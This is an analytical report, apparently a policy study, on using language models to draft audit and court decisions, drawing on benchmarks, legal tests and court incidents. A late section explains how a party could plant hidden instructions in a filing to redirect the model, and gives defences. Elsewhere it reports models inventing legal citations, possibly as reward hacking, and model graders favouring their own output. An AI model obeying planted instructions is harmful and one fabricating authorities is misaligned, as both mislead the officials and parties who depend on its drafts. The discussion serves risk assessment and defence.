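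Even a high correlation would not show that 0.429 is correct as an absolute figure. A marker that scored every draft 0.2 too low would still rank the drafts perfectly. Correlation can help decide which of two systems is better, but not whether a system is good enough.

INACIA's results suggest that the marking was uneven. The lowest recall is 0.059, so in every case GPT-4 found at least one of the auditor's elements in the draft. Yet the lowest precision is zero, so in at least one case it found none of the draft's elements in the auditor's text. If the two texts share a point, GPT-4 should find it in both comparisons. The most likely explanation is that the two lists of elements divided the texts differently. For example, the auditor's element "deny the urgent measure" would match a draft that denies it because a contract is already in force. But if the draft's element includes that reason,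 it would not match an auditor's text that gives a different one. Inconsistent marking by GPT-4 would produce the same pattern.

### The auditor's text is not the only good answer

The test counts every departure from the auditor's recommendations as an error, but auditors and judges also disagree with each other. In TBI's case, the TCU judges ordered the auction annulled, which the auditors' final instruction had not proposed. A draft that proposed annulment would therefore have lost marks.

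TCU's planners had allowed for this when they originally planned to have auditors choose from ranked lists. They distinguished a *possible* passage, which fits the case and its current stage, from the *correct* passage, defined as the one the auditor chose. By that distinction, proposing to hear the agency first when the auditor preferred to ask for documents is a much smaller failure than proposing something impossible at that stage, but on the checklists both count as a missing element.

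A low score can thus come from a bad draft, a defensible alternative or a few missing formalities, and nobody can tell how often each is the cause without reading the drafts. The team also did not measure how closely two auditors agree when they work independently on the same files, so there is no human standard to compare INACIA with. Its F1 of 0.43 would be impressive if two auditors typically reached 0.5 against each other, but poor if they reached 0.9.

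Pereira and colleagues also argue in INACIA's favour that an auditor can follow its reasoning. When INACIA finds that a complaint fails an admissibility criterion, it writes out why, so the auditor can look for the evidence and correct a mistaken finding. A wrong draft is more useful with reasons than without them, but how much more is unknown, because the team did not test whether the explanations helped auditors find errors faster or more often. The explanations also cover only what INACIA considered, so an auditor reading why one allegation failed would not learn that INACIA had left another off its list. This is a serious limit, since omission seems to have been INACIA's main fault.

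### "40% of cases"

Mitchell and colleagues describe the result differently in their article on AssertIA, which has two authors in common with the paper on INACIA. They write that the prototype managed to draft instructions, and that these coincided with the human instruction in 40% of cases. They don't explain what counted as coinciding, how many cases they compared or who judged them.

The article's number is almost identical to the mean recall of 0.401, so the article may be restating it. If so, it changes the meaning, because mean recall is the average share of the auditor's elements that a draft contained, not a share of cases. Ten drafts that each contained four of the auditor's ten elements would have a mean recall of 0.40, though none would match the auditor's text. A reader who took the article literally would expect four of the ten to be finished instructions and the other six to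 be failures.

The published scores even rule out one reading. Suppose that "coinciding" meant that a draft contained everything the auditor proposed, which is a recall of 1. Such cases lie far above the mean of 0.401, and a large number of them would push up the standard deviation. If 40% of the drafts had been complete and the rest had contained nothing, the standard deviation would have been 0.49, but the team reports 0.275. By Cantelli's inequality, a general limit on how many values can lie far above an average, the share of complete drafts was at most:

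0.275² / (0.275² + 0.599²) ≈ 0.17

where 0.599 is the distance from the mean to 1. So no more than about 21 of the 122 drafts can have contained all of the auditor's elements, and the true number may be much lower.

A looser standard could produce the 40%. If the F1 scores followed a bell curve, for example, about 38% of the drafts would score above 0.5, which might reasonably be called a match. Alternatively, TCU may have had auditors separately count how often the machine's proposed outcome matched their own. That count would be more useful than any of the checklist scores, but the article gives no sign of one.

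TCU did not consider the result good enough for a system that works alone. The prototype was a six-month proof of concept, and TCU could have ended the contract if the technology had failed. According to Mitchell and colleagues, it showed that the project was feasible and that an auditor has to work interactively with the machine, as auditors now do in AssertIA.

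## How well do newer models extract facts, apply law and recommend action?

Models released since the GPT-4 used in INACIA make few mistakes when they copy stated facts out of short, clean texts. They do much worse at writing legal arguments, and the main test of machine-written recommendations left the hardest part of the work to people. Recent papers don't always test recent models. *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations* (Edwards, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but even these are no longer the strongest available.

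### Extracting stated facts

The Dutch government's Advisory Council on IT Assessments reviews large public IT projects. *Using LLMs to extract key information from Dutch government reports* (van der Sluis, 2025) tested whether three models could label the council's reports by answering nine multiple-choice questions about each of ten reports. A council board member chose the questions, such as who uses the system and whether it is custom-made. The models read only the project description, which was at most a page long. Van der Sluis, a bachelor's student at Leiden University, wrote the answer key.

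Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 78 of the 90 answers right (87%), GPT-4o got 70 (78%) and a cheaper DeepSeek model got 66 (73%). These scores come from a second run; Claude got 72 right in the first. Van der Sluis reworded the prompts between runs but asked the same questions about the same reports, so the models would probably do slightly worse on new reports. Nine of the 14 correct answers that the three models gained came from clarifying that a new system replacing an old one counts as "replacement" and not as "new development", so those earlier mistakes came from the categories rather than from misreading the reports.

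The second run also added a sentence telling the models to choose the most obvious answer. On the seven questions that van der Sluis had not changed, 30 of the 210 answers changed. When Claude received identical prompts three times, only 2 of its 270 answers differed. An institution that only repeats a test with the same prompt could conclude that its system is stable, even though a small edit to the prompt might change one answer in seven.

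For 22 of the 90 questions, the description did not contain the information needed, and the models sometimes guessed instead of saying so. In another case, all three models listed the same three programs at a medicines agency, but two called them "a few applications" and the third called them "an application landscape". Nobody had defined the difference between the two terms.

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) reports higher scores on a narrower task. Poland's Public Procurement Office started the project to find out how models could support the National Appeal Chamber, a tribunal that hears bidders' appeals. The Chamber checks formalities such as the filing date, the fee and the representative's power of attorney before it considers the merits. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, extracted yes-or-no facts from descriptions of 101 cases with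 an average F1 of 97.3%, and got dates, amounts and counts right 98.1% of the time. Fixed code then calculated the deadline and wrote the standard sentences.

Each case required 16 such facts. The accuracy figures that Karp and colleagues publish for each fact imply that GPT-4.1 got all 16 right in between 73% and 95% of cases, depending on how often its errors fell in the same case. If the errors were independent, the share would be about 76%. Averages can also hide errors in rare but important cases. Only 4% of the appeals were late, so a program that treated every appeal as timely would be right 96% of the time but miss every appeal that the Chamber should reject for lateness.

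The test was easier than real work because the descriptions stated the facts plainly. Karp and colleagues point out that in a live case, someone has to find the facts in a collection of documents. Their system also treated a formal requirement as met if the text did not mention it. INACIA instead answered no on admissibility when it found no confirmation. With either default, the reader does not learn that the fact is missing.

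### Writing a judgment

Karp and colleagues also gave three models the exam that people must pass to join the Chamber. They ran the test after the human candidates had finished, with the same time limits, and submitted the models' answers without corrections. The models could search statutes, commentary and past rulings, but the human candidates worked from memory.

The first part of the exam had 50 multiple-choice questions. GPT-4.1 scored 74% and Bielik, a much smaller Polish model, scored 70%. Claude 4 Sonnet ran out of time after 30 questions and got 20 of them right. GPT-4.1 had reached 88.4% on past exams, but the team had used those exams to choose its search method. The examiners had expected more than 90%.

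The second part was a written judgment in a case about a bidder with an incomplete document. Under the official solution, the appeal succeeded because the buyer should have asked for the missing material. A candidate needed 50 points out of 100 and no fundamental errors to pass. Both the official jury and GPT-4o marked the three judgments. GPT-4o had the marking criteria and the official solution.

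| | Jury, use of legal provisions (of 30) | Jury, total (of 100) | GPT-4o, use of legal provisions (of 30) | GPT-4o, total (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 37 | 28 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0 | 30 | 28 | 90 |
| Bielik | 0 | 8 | 28 | 85 |

Claude reached a largely correct outcome but supported it with misapplied and non-existent articles. GPT-4.1's text looked most like a real ruling, and the jury at first thought it was sound. On a closer reading, the jury found that the model had raised a problem that was not in the case and filled its reasoning with irrelevant rulings. All three models got the composition of the panel wrong.

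Karp and colleagues conclude that factual correctness averaged 72% and that legal reasoning was less than 40% accurate, but they do not show how they calculated either figure. The legal reasoning figure is consistent with the jury's total scores, the highest of which was 37. The 72% does not match the jury's marks for factual analysis, which ranged from 4 to 8 out of 30. It may come from the multiple-choice test, where they report scores of 70 to 74 points.

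The exam is weaker evidence than the marks suggest, because it had only one written case and the jury knew that models had written the texts, which may have made the marking harsher. The poor results were also partly due to the search program, which matched wording and so fetched provisions from unrelated statutes that used similar terms. However, citations to articles that do not exist are errors regardless of how strictly the jury marked.

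GPT-4o's marks are a reason to be cautious about any test that uses a model as examiner, as INACIA's did. Its scores for the best and worst judgments differed by only 5 points, while the jury's differed by 29. GPT-4o also gave nearly full marks in the category where the jury gave none.

### Choosing an answer and writing one

Manrique and colleagues tested newer models, without access to search, on 1,042 questions about Colombian law. Students and the project's legal team wrote the questions, and specialists reviewed them. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on the 305 multiple-choice questions, scoring 90.5%. GPT-5.4 did best on the 737 questions that called for a written answer, with a correctness score of 0.451 out of 1.

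Two other models produced that score by comparing each answer with a specialist's reference answer. Three quarters of the score is an F1 for the statements that the two answers share, so it does not mean that 45% of the model's answers were right. As with INACIA, a correct point that is missing from the reference answer can count against the model. A legal expert and two students also marked a sample without knowing which model had written each answer, and judged 41.8% of the answers useful to a practising lawyer. The sample covered all 15 models, some from 2024, so the share for the best ones is probably higher.

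Marking by models worked better here than in the Polish study. GPT-5.4 marked a subset of the answers after splitting each reference answer into separate ideas. Its marks ranked the 15 models in nearly the same order as the human team's did (a rank correlation of 0.88). They were about half a point lower than the humans' on a five-point scale, whereas GPT-4o's marks in the Polish study were far too high. The improvement may be due to better models or to the finer marking scheme. In both studies, a human would still need to check the absolute level of the model's marks.

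Two of the Colombian results matter particularly to audit institutions. Administrative law, which governs much of their work, had the lowest scores for written answers and tied for the lowest in multiple choice. A majority vote of all 15 models scored 84.3% on multiple choice, less than Gemini 3.1 Pro alone, because models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

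Some of the hardest questions required an exact fact, such as which judge wrote a ruling or which article of a 2022 statute lists a mediator's duties. A system that can look up the ruling or the statute should do much better on these. Models also scored badly on questions about conflicts between legal norms or about how several provisions fit together, where they must interpret the right text as well as find it.

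### False citations

Of 5,140 citations to legal norms in the Colombian answers, 53.2% were correct. Another 45.2% referred to a real norm that did not support the claim, and the remaining 1.6% referred to a norm that does not exist. A program that only checked whether each norm exists would have caught about 3% of the incorrect citations.

The share of correct citations ranged from 23.1% for an Nvidia model to 90.3% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 also classified the citations, so it may have missed some of its own errors. Wherever the human checkers disagreed with its classification, it had marked a bad citation as correct, so the true rates are more likely to be below these figures than above them. Even at 90.3%, a draft with ten citations would have all ten right only about 36% of the time, if errors were independent.

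Results for one country's law may not hold for another's. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) asked three models for the articles that govern particular points of data protection. The models cited a wrong, repealed or non-existent article in 0% to 6% of answers on the EU's data protection regulation, but in 60% to 77% on the Saudi equivalent, probably because they had seen far more text about the European law in training. A good score on well-known legislation would therefore be weak evidence of how a model handles a court of accounts' internal rules.

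Models make fewer of these errors when they search a legal database before answering, but they still make some. In a 2024 test by Magesh and colleagues, cited by Manrique and colleagues, commercial research tools such as Lexis+ AI and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research answered 17% to 33% of queries incorrectly. These figures cover all false answers, not only false citations, and predate the current models.

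Newer models do not always invent fewer citations. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) found no consistent fall in the share of invented case citations from one GPT model to the next, and *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024. The wording of the prompt also affects the rate. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), models invented 17.9% of their citations on legal questions under a neutral prompt, the lowest rate of any field tested. When the prompt signalled that citations were expected, the rate for law rose to within a percentage point of the rate for medicine. The 17.9% figure is somewhat too low, because the study did not count citations that its checkers could not trace. Instructing a model to support every statement with a ruling, even as a safeguard, could lead it to invent more citations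 if it has no rulings to draw on.

### Following precedent: virtue or defect?

Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a case that Spamann and Klöhn had earlier given to 31 US federal judges and 91 law students. In the case, a military commander appeals against his conviction for aiding war crimes, arguing that he did not specifically direct his help towards the crimes. Half of the versions included a precedent that favoured upholding the conviction because it did not require specific direction, and the other half included one that favoured overturning it. The defendant was either remorseful and active in reconciliation or openly contemptuous of the tribunal, a difference meant to be irrelevant to the legal question.

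GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times and wrote a paragraph of reasons. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction, with rates recalculated from the differences and regression results that Posner and Saran publish.

| Precedent favours | Defendant | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upholding | Sympathetic | 100% | 40% | 91% |
| Upholding | Unsympathetic | 96% | 100% | 92% |
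| Overturning | Sympathetic | 80% | 83% | 60% |
| Overturning | Unsympathetic | 72% | 88% | 61% |

Posner and Saran call GPT-4o a formalist, meaning it applies legal rules and disregards everything else. It differed from the judges mostly in the first row, where most judges overturned the sympathetic defendant's conviction even though the precedent favoured upholding it, and GPT-4o never did. The 31 judges were spread over four versions, so that row covers only about eight of them. GPT-4o was also not strictly formalist, since it upheld 76% of the convictions that the precedent favoured overturning. Posner and Saran suspect a general bias towards upholding.

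GPT-4o arguably behaved as a judge should. A conviction should not depend on whether the defendant is likeable, and parties can plan around rules only if courts follow them. None of the human judges mentioned sympathy in their reasons, so if sympathy swayed them, the losing side could not have contested it. Three of the 31 judges also wrote reasons that pointed to the opposite of their decision, which GPT-4o never did. Nor are human judges always wise to depart from a rule. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) continues this research with a dispute over which jurisdiction's law applies. Human judges reached inconsistent results in that case and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

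On the other reading, the judges were doing part of their job. Legislators cannot foresee every case, and a judge who departs from a rule when it leads to a bad result keeps the law tolerable. Posner and Saran lean this way, arguing that GPT-4o decided much as the students did and that hardly anyone thinks students decide cases better than judges. This argument is weaker than it looks, because students can be right on a particular question where judges are wrong. Posner and Saran accept that no objective standard shows which group decided better.

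When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to decide as a legal realist and weigh the consequences and morality of a ruling, it still upheld the sympathetic defendant's conviction every time. It changed only its reasons, defending the same result on policy grounds. A paragraph about context in a model's draft therefore does not prove that the context affected its proposal.

Posner and Saran repeated the experiment with newer models, up to Gemini 3 Pro, and most again decided more like the students than like the judges. GPT-4.1 was the exception. It tended to decide against the precedent at one randomness setting, but at a slightly higher setting it followed the precedent and also responded to sympathy. An institution that changes its model, or even a setting, may unintentionally change how its system treats precedent.

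### Recommending action

Edwards and colleagues built a test from 110 British and American reports on care homes, foster care and serious incidents involving children. These reports are closer to GAO's audits than to a TCU case. Two people read each report and picked out passages of evidence and the recommendations that followed from them, 493 in all. GPT-4o, Command R+ and a small version of LLaMA 3 then wrote their own recommendations from the evidence.

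Public policy experts rated a random sample of 240 recommendations written by GPT-4o. On a scale from 1 to 3, the recommendations scored about 2.8 for relevance to the evidence and about 2.5 for agreement with the human recommendation. The experts thought an agency could put about 60% of them into practice, but they did not rate the human recommendations in the same way, so there is no human figure to compare this with.

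People had also done most of the work before GPT-4o started. They had selected the relevant evidence, which averaged between 200 and 750 tokens, from reports that averaged between 8,000 and 13,000. They had dropped any recommendation without a clear link to evidence in the report, which excluded cases where an author relied on wider knowledge.

Even in the pairs they kept, the recommendation did not always follow from the evidence. In one child-protection report, the evidence was that a chart of the family's relationships would have given a fuller picture. The human authors recommended that a body called SHIELD prepare a seven-minute briefing on gut feelings and professional curiosity, and refresh its website. A model could reasonably propose training staff to draw such charts, but it would need information about what SHIELD does and what its staff already receive to propose the briefing.

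Prompts written by subject experts gave better results than generic ones on most measures. No automatic score closely matched the experts' judgments, and GPT-4o and Command R+ both tended to rate their own recommendations higher. The experts also agreed poorly with one another.

### What better models fix

The clearest improvement is that newer models can handle longer files. GPT-4o could take 128,000 tokens, but the trial judgments in the war crimes case averaged 229,000, so Posner and Saran had to give it summaries. Gemini 3 Pro processed the full judgments. For a complaint like TBI's, skipping the summary removes one chance of losing the allegation that decides the case. The model must still identify that allegation among the others, and none of these studies tested this on a complete case file. The newest models in the studies, GPT-5.4 and its contemporaries, answered self-contained questions.

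Extraction should also keep improving, but better models cannot fix some of the remaining errors. For example, no model can reliably apply the Dutch council's distinction between a few applications and a landscape until the council defines it. A stronger model and a good search program both help with citations, but it is still necessary to check that each cited ruling exists and supports the sentence that cites it.

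When evidence is missing, the answer may not be in the file. A good system can detect the gap, but someone still has to obtain the missing information. For the written exam, Karp and colleagues had their system label an allegation "undecidable" if the facts were insufficient, so that it would not dismiss a claim merely because the file was incomplete.

Disputed law makes it harder for models to answer correctly and for tests to score their answers. All 15 models failed a Colombian question about when the criminal law begins to protect life, which Manrique and colleagues attribute to contested doctrine. The test had only one correct option, so it counted 15 errors where there may have been reasonable disagreement. The court had not settled the question in the road-design case, so no answer key could have scored a model's choice between the two judges there either.

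Discretion remains even when the facts and the law are clear, as with the choice between a notice and an annulment in TBI's case. A model that imitates past cases would tend to propose the remedy that was more common in them, and the institution would end up with a policy on remedies that nobody had decided on.

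## What can go wrong when model output enters a case file?

Judges in the United States, Argentina and India have issued rulings that contained text or research from language models, and courts later withdrew or set aside several of them. Most of the known errors are inventions, such as a nonexistent precedent or witness, because a reader can confirm these by looking them up. Omissions, such as a missing allegation, are harder to find, so they may be more common than the known cases suggest.

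### Flawed rulings from judges and their staff

On 20 July 2025, Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law that restricts diversity programmes in public schools and colleges. Robinson (2026) reports in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* that his order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case, attributed four phrases to the law that are not in it, and cited declarations by four people who do not appear in the record. The state's lawyers pointed out errors two days later, and Wingate replaced the order. In a letter to the courts' administrative office, Wingate (2025) said that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order, and that his chambers had mistakenly posted an early draft before the usual review.

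This explains the first version but not the replacement, which still cited a case that does not exist. On 22 October 2026 a federal appeals court vacated Wingate's injunction against the law and moved the case to another judge. It imposed no sanction and did not decide whether the law is constitutional. Wingate had removed the original order from public view, and the appeals court called itself "lucky" that the state's lawyers had attached a copy to a motion.

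Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew a ruling in a shareholders' suit against the drug company CorMedix in July 2025. The company's lawyers had found statements attributed to the defendants that they said they never made, quotations that do not appear in the rulings cited, and cases whose outcomes were misstated, according to a letter to Neals from the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, Grassley (2025). A law student working as an intern had used ChatGPT for research, although Neals (2025) says he had told his staff not to use such tools. Like Wingate, he says an early draft went out before review. He has since put the ban in writing. Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings* reports that his corrected ruling came to the same result. A footnote in the corrected ruling mentions a draft issued by accident but does not mention ChatGPT.

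In October 2025, appeal judges in the Argentine province of Chubut annulled a robbery conviction because a chatbot's remark had been left in the ruling. A criminal judge had sentenced the defendant to two and a half years in prison that June. The remark, "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste", appeared just above the section rejecting the defence's objections to the main evidence, which was camera footage and an expert's comparison of that footage with the defendant and his car. The defence had appealed on other grounds, but the appeal judges noticed the remark. They reasoned that nobody could tell what the judge had asked the chatbot to do, or whether he had left the decision to it, and added that without the remark they would never have found out about the chatbot (Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel, *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A*, 2025).

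The province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, reversed the annulment in March 2026. It held in *Provincia del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja* that a court may annul a ruling only if an irregularity has seriously affected a constitutional guarantee or harmed a party, and that using a chatbot does not prove either. A judge must give reasons that others can check, but need not disclose the tools used to reach them. The province's AI guidelines bind judges, but breaking them does not automatically void a ruling. A new panel must now decide the defence's original appeal.

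India's Supreme Court is much stricter about invented precedents. In *Pooja Ramesh Singh versus Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026), the judges declared that a decision is void if any invented material enters it, whether or not the material affected the result. The case began in August 2024, when a company law tribunal in Mumbai opened insolvency proceedings against a firm that had guaranteed another company's loans. The tribunal relied on six precedents, all wholly or partly false, and an appeal tribunal repeated them a year later without noticing. The appellant's lawyer pointed them out to the Supreme Court. The bank on the other side stated in an affidavit that its lawyers had not cited them and that the tribunal had found them itself. The judges set aside both rulings and sent the case back to the start, 22 months after the first ruling.

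The legal news site JurisHour reports that defendants in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh accused a trial court of relying on invented rulings. The High Court agreed that the rulings appeared to come from AI, but it upheld the trial court's order on the merits. India's Supreme Court then took up the case and, according to Law and Other Things, described reliance on such rulings as misconduct, not a mere error.

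The Indian rule gives courts a strong reason to check citations, but it also puts the parties through a new hearing because of the court's mistake, even if the result was right. The Chubut rule avoids this, but a party can rarely show that a chatbot caused harm if the judge does not have to disclose its use. The two courts also dealt with different faults, since the objection to the Argentine ruling was about how the judge had written it, not about invented precedents.

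None of these rulings came from an audit institution, but that is weak evidence that audit institutions avoid such errors, because fewer outsiders are both able and motivated to find errors in their work. In the American and Indian cases, the losing side's lawyers found the errors. An agency will object to a false statement about itself in an audit report, but it has little reason to check a report that clears it. A person who complains to TCU may have no chance to correct a draft.

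### Faults in the model and faults in what people feed in

A more accurate model would not prevent all of these failures. In its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates private audit firms in the UK, divides the "risk of deficient output" into faults in the system and faults in the input it receives while it runs. The table applies these categories to a complaint at TCU.

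| Where the fault arises | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| System: the language model | The model invents a ruling | A better model, and a check against the source |
| System: another component | Character recognition turns a 5 into a 6 | Better scanning, and a look at the page image |
| System: the components together | A summary of a summary drops the condition attached to a request | Fewer steps, with the original text available at each |
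| Input: staff | An auditor uploads the complaint without its annexes | A list of the files that the system received |
| Input: information the system looks up | The collection of statutes still contains a repealed article | Someone responsible for keeping it current |

The Financial Reporting Council lists five faults of the model itself: hallucination, omission, distortion of meaning or emphasis, faulty reasoning, and inconsistency. It counts a bad prompt as a system fault if the designers wrote it and as an input fault if the user did. For example, an auditor who asks for a summary of a complex document without saying what matters may get one that shortens every part equally.

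This division is useful because different people have to fix each kind of fault. It also shows that a test on clean case descriptions, like the Polish one, leaves out the scans, the missing annexes and the auditor's instructions.

The guidance treats misuse as a separate risk, in which a person misunderstands correct output. For example, a hurried reader could take INACIA's "rejected" verdict on danger in delay to mean that the complaint itself had failed.

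### Invented authorities and facts

Legal citations follow a regular pattern, so a model can easily produce a convincing one for a ruling that does not exist. Three of the six precedents cited in the Mumbai ruling do not exist. A fourth had a real reference number but the wrong case name, and the paragraph it quoted is not in the judgment. The other two had correct names and numbers, but the quoted paragraphs do not exist. A program that checked only names and numbers would have accepted these two and missed most of the bad citations in the Colombian study.

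An accurate quotation can still mislead if the ruling went the other way. The lawyers in the CorMedix case said this was true of some rulings Neals had cited. A reviewer has to confirm that the ruling exists, that it contains the passage, and that the court decided as the draft claims. Wingate now has his clerks print every cited case and attach it to the final draft, and a second clerk reviews the draft before he sees it. The reviewer still has to read the attached cases to make these checks.

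Someone had to search the case file to discover that four witnesses in Wingate's order were missing from it, because no legal database would have shown this. Many audit disputes concern dates and amounts, so each factual statement needs a link to a document and page as much as each legal statement needs a link to a ruling.

### Missing claims and evidence

A draft can leave out an allegation even if every sentence in it is true. The Financial Reporting Council attributes omissions partly to the limit on how much text a model can process at once and partly to the model's uneven attention to that text. Omissions also occur when a file never reaches the model.

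INACIA's main fault was probably leaving things out, but none of the court incidents came to light because someone noticed an omission. The lawyers who found the false quotations had text they could look up, which an omission doesn't provide.

An institution could look for omissions by having software mark every passage of the complaint and every annex that the draft does not refer to. The auditor would then read those before signing. Most would be irrelevant, but an unread reply like TBI's would be among them. This method would not catch a passage that the draft cites but misstates.

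### The wrong rule prevails

A model can quote a real rule accurately and still be wrong about whether it applies. Suppose a lawyer in Chubut asks a system whether a judge's undisclosed use of a chatbot voids a ruling. The right answer has been no since March 2026, but if the search finds only the appeal judges' decision of October 2025, the system will answer yes, with genuine quotations and a detailed argument.

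The two Chubut courts also disagreed about the legal weight of the province's AI guidelines. The appeal judges relied heavily on them, while the highest court held that they create no new grounds for annulment beyond those in the code of criminal procedure. A model that retrieved both texts would still need information about which one takes precedence, and INACIA had little information of this kind.

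Part of the remedy is to store each rule and ruling with its date, its rank and any later decision that changed it. If the law clearly settles which rule prevails, lawyers can write that down for the system to apply. If it does not, as in the dispute over past penalties in the road-design tender, the draft should set out both readings and leave the choice to the auditor.

### Unequal treatment and weakly written complaints

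Two auditors who word their requests differently can get different proposals for similar cases. Van der Sluis's Dutch test showed how sensitive models are to such wording. An institution can reduce these differences by maintaining common prompts and by using fixed code for questions that a clear rule settles.

A harder problem is whether a system treats some complainants worse than others. Pereira and colleagues consider INACIA "relatively shielded" from bias because complaints are not directed against individuals, the analysis uses no individual traits, and the prompts tie the model's answers to statutes, past rulings and earlier cases.

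A dispute about a bankruptcy certificate does not usually involve a defendant's age, race or criminal record, as a bail decision might, but these files still contain information about people. When an individual complained, INACIA's form recorded the person's name and identity number, so the model received both even if no one told it to use them. A case about an agency can also end with a penalty for a named official, although INACIA drafted only the initial instruction.

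Companies can be treated unequally too. A large bidder can pay a law firm to write its complaint, while a small one may write its own. Clear writing is one of TCU's admissibility criteria, and a model could mistake plain or clumsy language for an unclear allegation. INACIA's keyword search and its default answer of no on admissibility could further disadvantage an unusually worded complaint.

Basing a model's answers on past cases protects against invented law, but not against the habits of the people who decided those cases. If auditors had been quicker to dismiss complaints from people without lawyers, a model that relied on their decisions would tend to do the same. A model might also help such people by finding a sound allegation in a muddled complaint that a tired reader would have given up on.

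Pereira and colleagues report no test of which effect is stronger. TCU could find out by having someone write a complaint in professional and in clumsy language, keeping the facts and evidence the same, and comparing the resulting proposals. It could run the same comparison changing only the complainant's name. Until someone does this, Pereira and colleagues' argument supports the claim that the risk of bias from traits such as race or age is low, but not that complainants are treated equally.

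### Instructions hidden in documents

A model receives both its instructions and the case documents as text, so it can process a sentence in a document as an instruction. A party could exploit this by filing a document that contains instructions to the model, perhaps hidden from human readers. TCU is exposed to this because it accepts complaints from anyone, in any format, and the people who file them have an interest in the outcome.

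The court incidents above resulted from carelessness, and none involved hidden instructions. A hidden instruction would be deliberate, and its author could keep adjusting it until it worked, so the error rate on ordinary files is a poor measure of this risk.

Designers can separate filings from instructions, compare the text the model receives with what is visible on the page, and flag passages that seem to address software. These measures will not stop every attempt to plant instructions in a filing. The system should also need an auditor's approval before it can send, delete or change anything in the case, so that a successful attempt can only produce a bad draft.

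### Confidential material

Case files can contain personal data, trade secrets and evidence that a suspect has not yet seen. Anyone who pastes this material into a public chatbot gives it to an outside company. In a letter to the US cybersecurity agency CISA, Grassley cites a January 2026 Politico report that the government's acting cyber chief had uploaded sensitive files to a public version of ChatGPT. A busy clerk without security expertise could do the same.

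The two American judges denied any such leak. Wingate wrote that his clerk had entered no confidential information, and Neals wrote that his intern had no access to any. In Argentina, the appeal judges noticed that the section the chatbot wrote contained the names of people involved in the trial, and concluded that the judge had not protected their identities as the guidelines require. Their conclusion is plausible but not certain, because he could have added the names later.

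INACIA ran on Azure, Microsoft's commercial cloud service, which gives an institution more control than a public chatbot does. Pereira and colleagues call data security a relatively minor risk because they were building INACIA to be compatible with TCU's existing systems. But the contract still has to specify who can read the files, how long the supplier keeps them, and whether it may use them for training, because compatibility doesn't determine any of these.

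A ban on public chatbots is not enough either, as Neals's intern showed. Staff are less likely to use one if they have an approved tool that does what they need. The institution can also remove names before a file reaches the model, at least for tasks that do not need them, and record who sent what.

### Dependence on a supplier and changes to the model

INACIA's users could choose only from the language models that Microsoft offered on Azure, and Microsoft also supplied the program that read scanned pages. Relying on one supplier exposes an institution to price rises, outages and the withdrawal of a model that its prompts were designed for. An audit institution may also have to examine government contracts with that supplier, which is awkward when the supplier can switch off the institution's drafting system.

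Staff can also become dependent on the system. The Financial Reporting Council mentions gradual loss of human expertise as a risk to audit firms, and the Supreme Court of India warns against habitually delegating thought. If auditors stopped writing instructions themselves, TCU could not easily return to manual work when the system failed. TCU could guard against this by having auditors draft some cases without the system. It could also avoid dependence on one supplier by keeping its prompts and test cases in a form that works with other models.

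A new model version can also change the proposals even when the law stays the same. Two firms might file the same complaint a week apart and get different drafts because the supplier updated the model in between. Each draft could look reasonable on its own, so the auditors handling them might not notice the difference. Posner and Saran's results with different models make this a realistic concern.

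An institution should keep to one version of the model, record that version with every draft, and run a set of old cases through any new version before switching. If the drafts differ, someone with authority over the cases has to decide whether the change is acceptable. The supplier may eventually retire the old version, so the institution needs to compare the two while both are available.

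## Does human review catch the errors?

Reviewers catch many of the errors in a model's draft but miss others, especially omissions. Institutions still rely on review as their main safeguard. Pereira and colleagues write that INACIA only suggests directions to the auditor, who has the final say and full responsibility for the recommendation. Courts that let judges use such tools give similar assurances.

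Making someone responsible for an error does not make the error easier to find. Review works only if the reviewer can see the error, has time and a reason to look for it, and is free to disagree with the draft.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer can expose an invented ruling by searching for it in a database, but a misreading of a real ruling is harder to spot. American public defenders quoted in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) found misleading summaries and inaccurate interpretations more difficult to detect than citation errors. One gave the example of asking a commercial research tool whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity. The answer sounds reasonable and cites a case, but reading the case shows that it does not support the answer. GPT-4.1's judgment in the Polish exam also convinced the expert jury at first.

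Human reviewers often have little time. When a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit, an American court can grant the plaintiff a default judgment, but its staff should first check that the claim meets the legal requirements. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* that staff lawyers at the Los Angeles Superior Court spend four minutes checking a debt case against more than a dozen requirements. The files average about 55 pages, so the lawyers have just over four seconds a page. In 188 cases where the court had granted judgment, the researchers found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment, 10% should have ended in a smaller sum, and 32% had errors that the plaintiff should have corrected first. Court staff had reviewed these cases without the AI assistant that the researchers later built.

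Reviewers have less motive to check drafts that are usually good. An auditor who has found nothing wrong in the last fifty has little motive to open the file for the next one. Written rules do not always make up for this. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) describes a law firm that required its lawyers to verify AI output independently, yet one of them filed documents containing invented material. The chambers of Judges Wingate and Neals also had a review step, but by the judges' own account the flawed drafts did not go through it.

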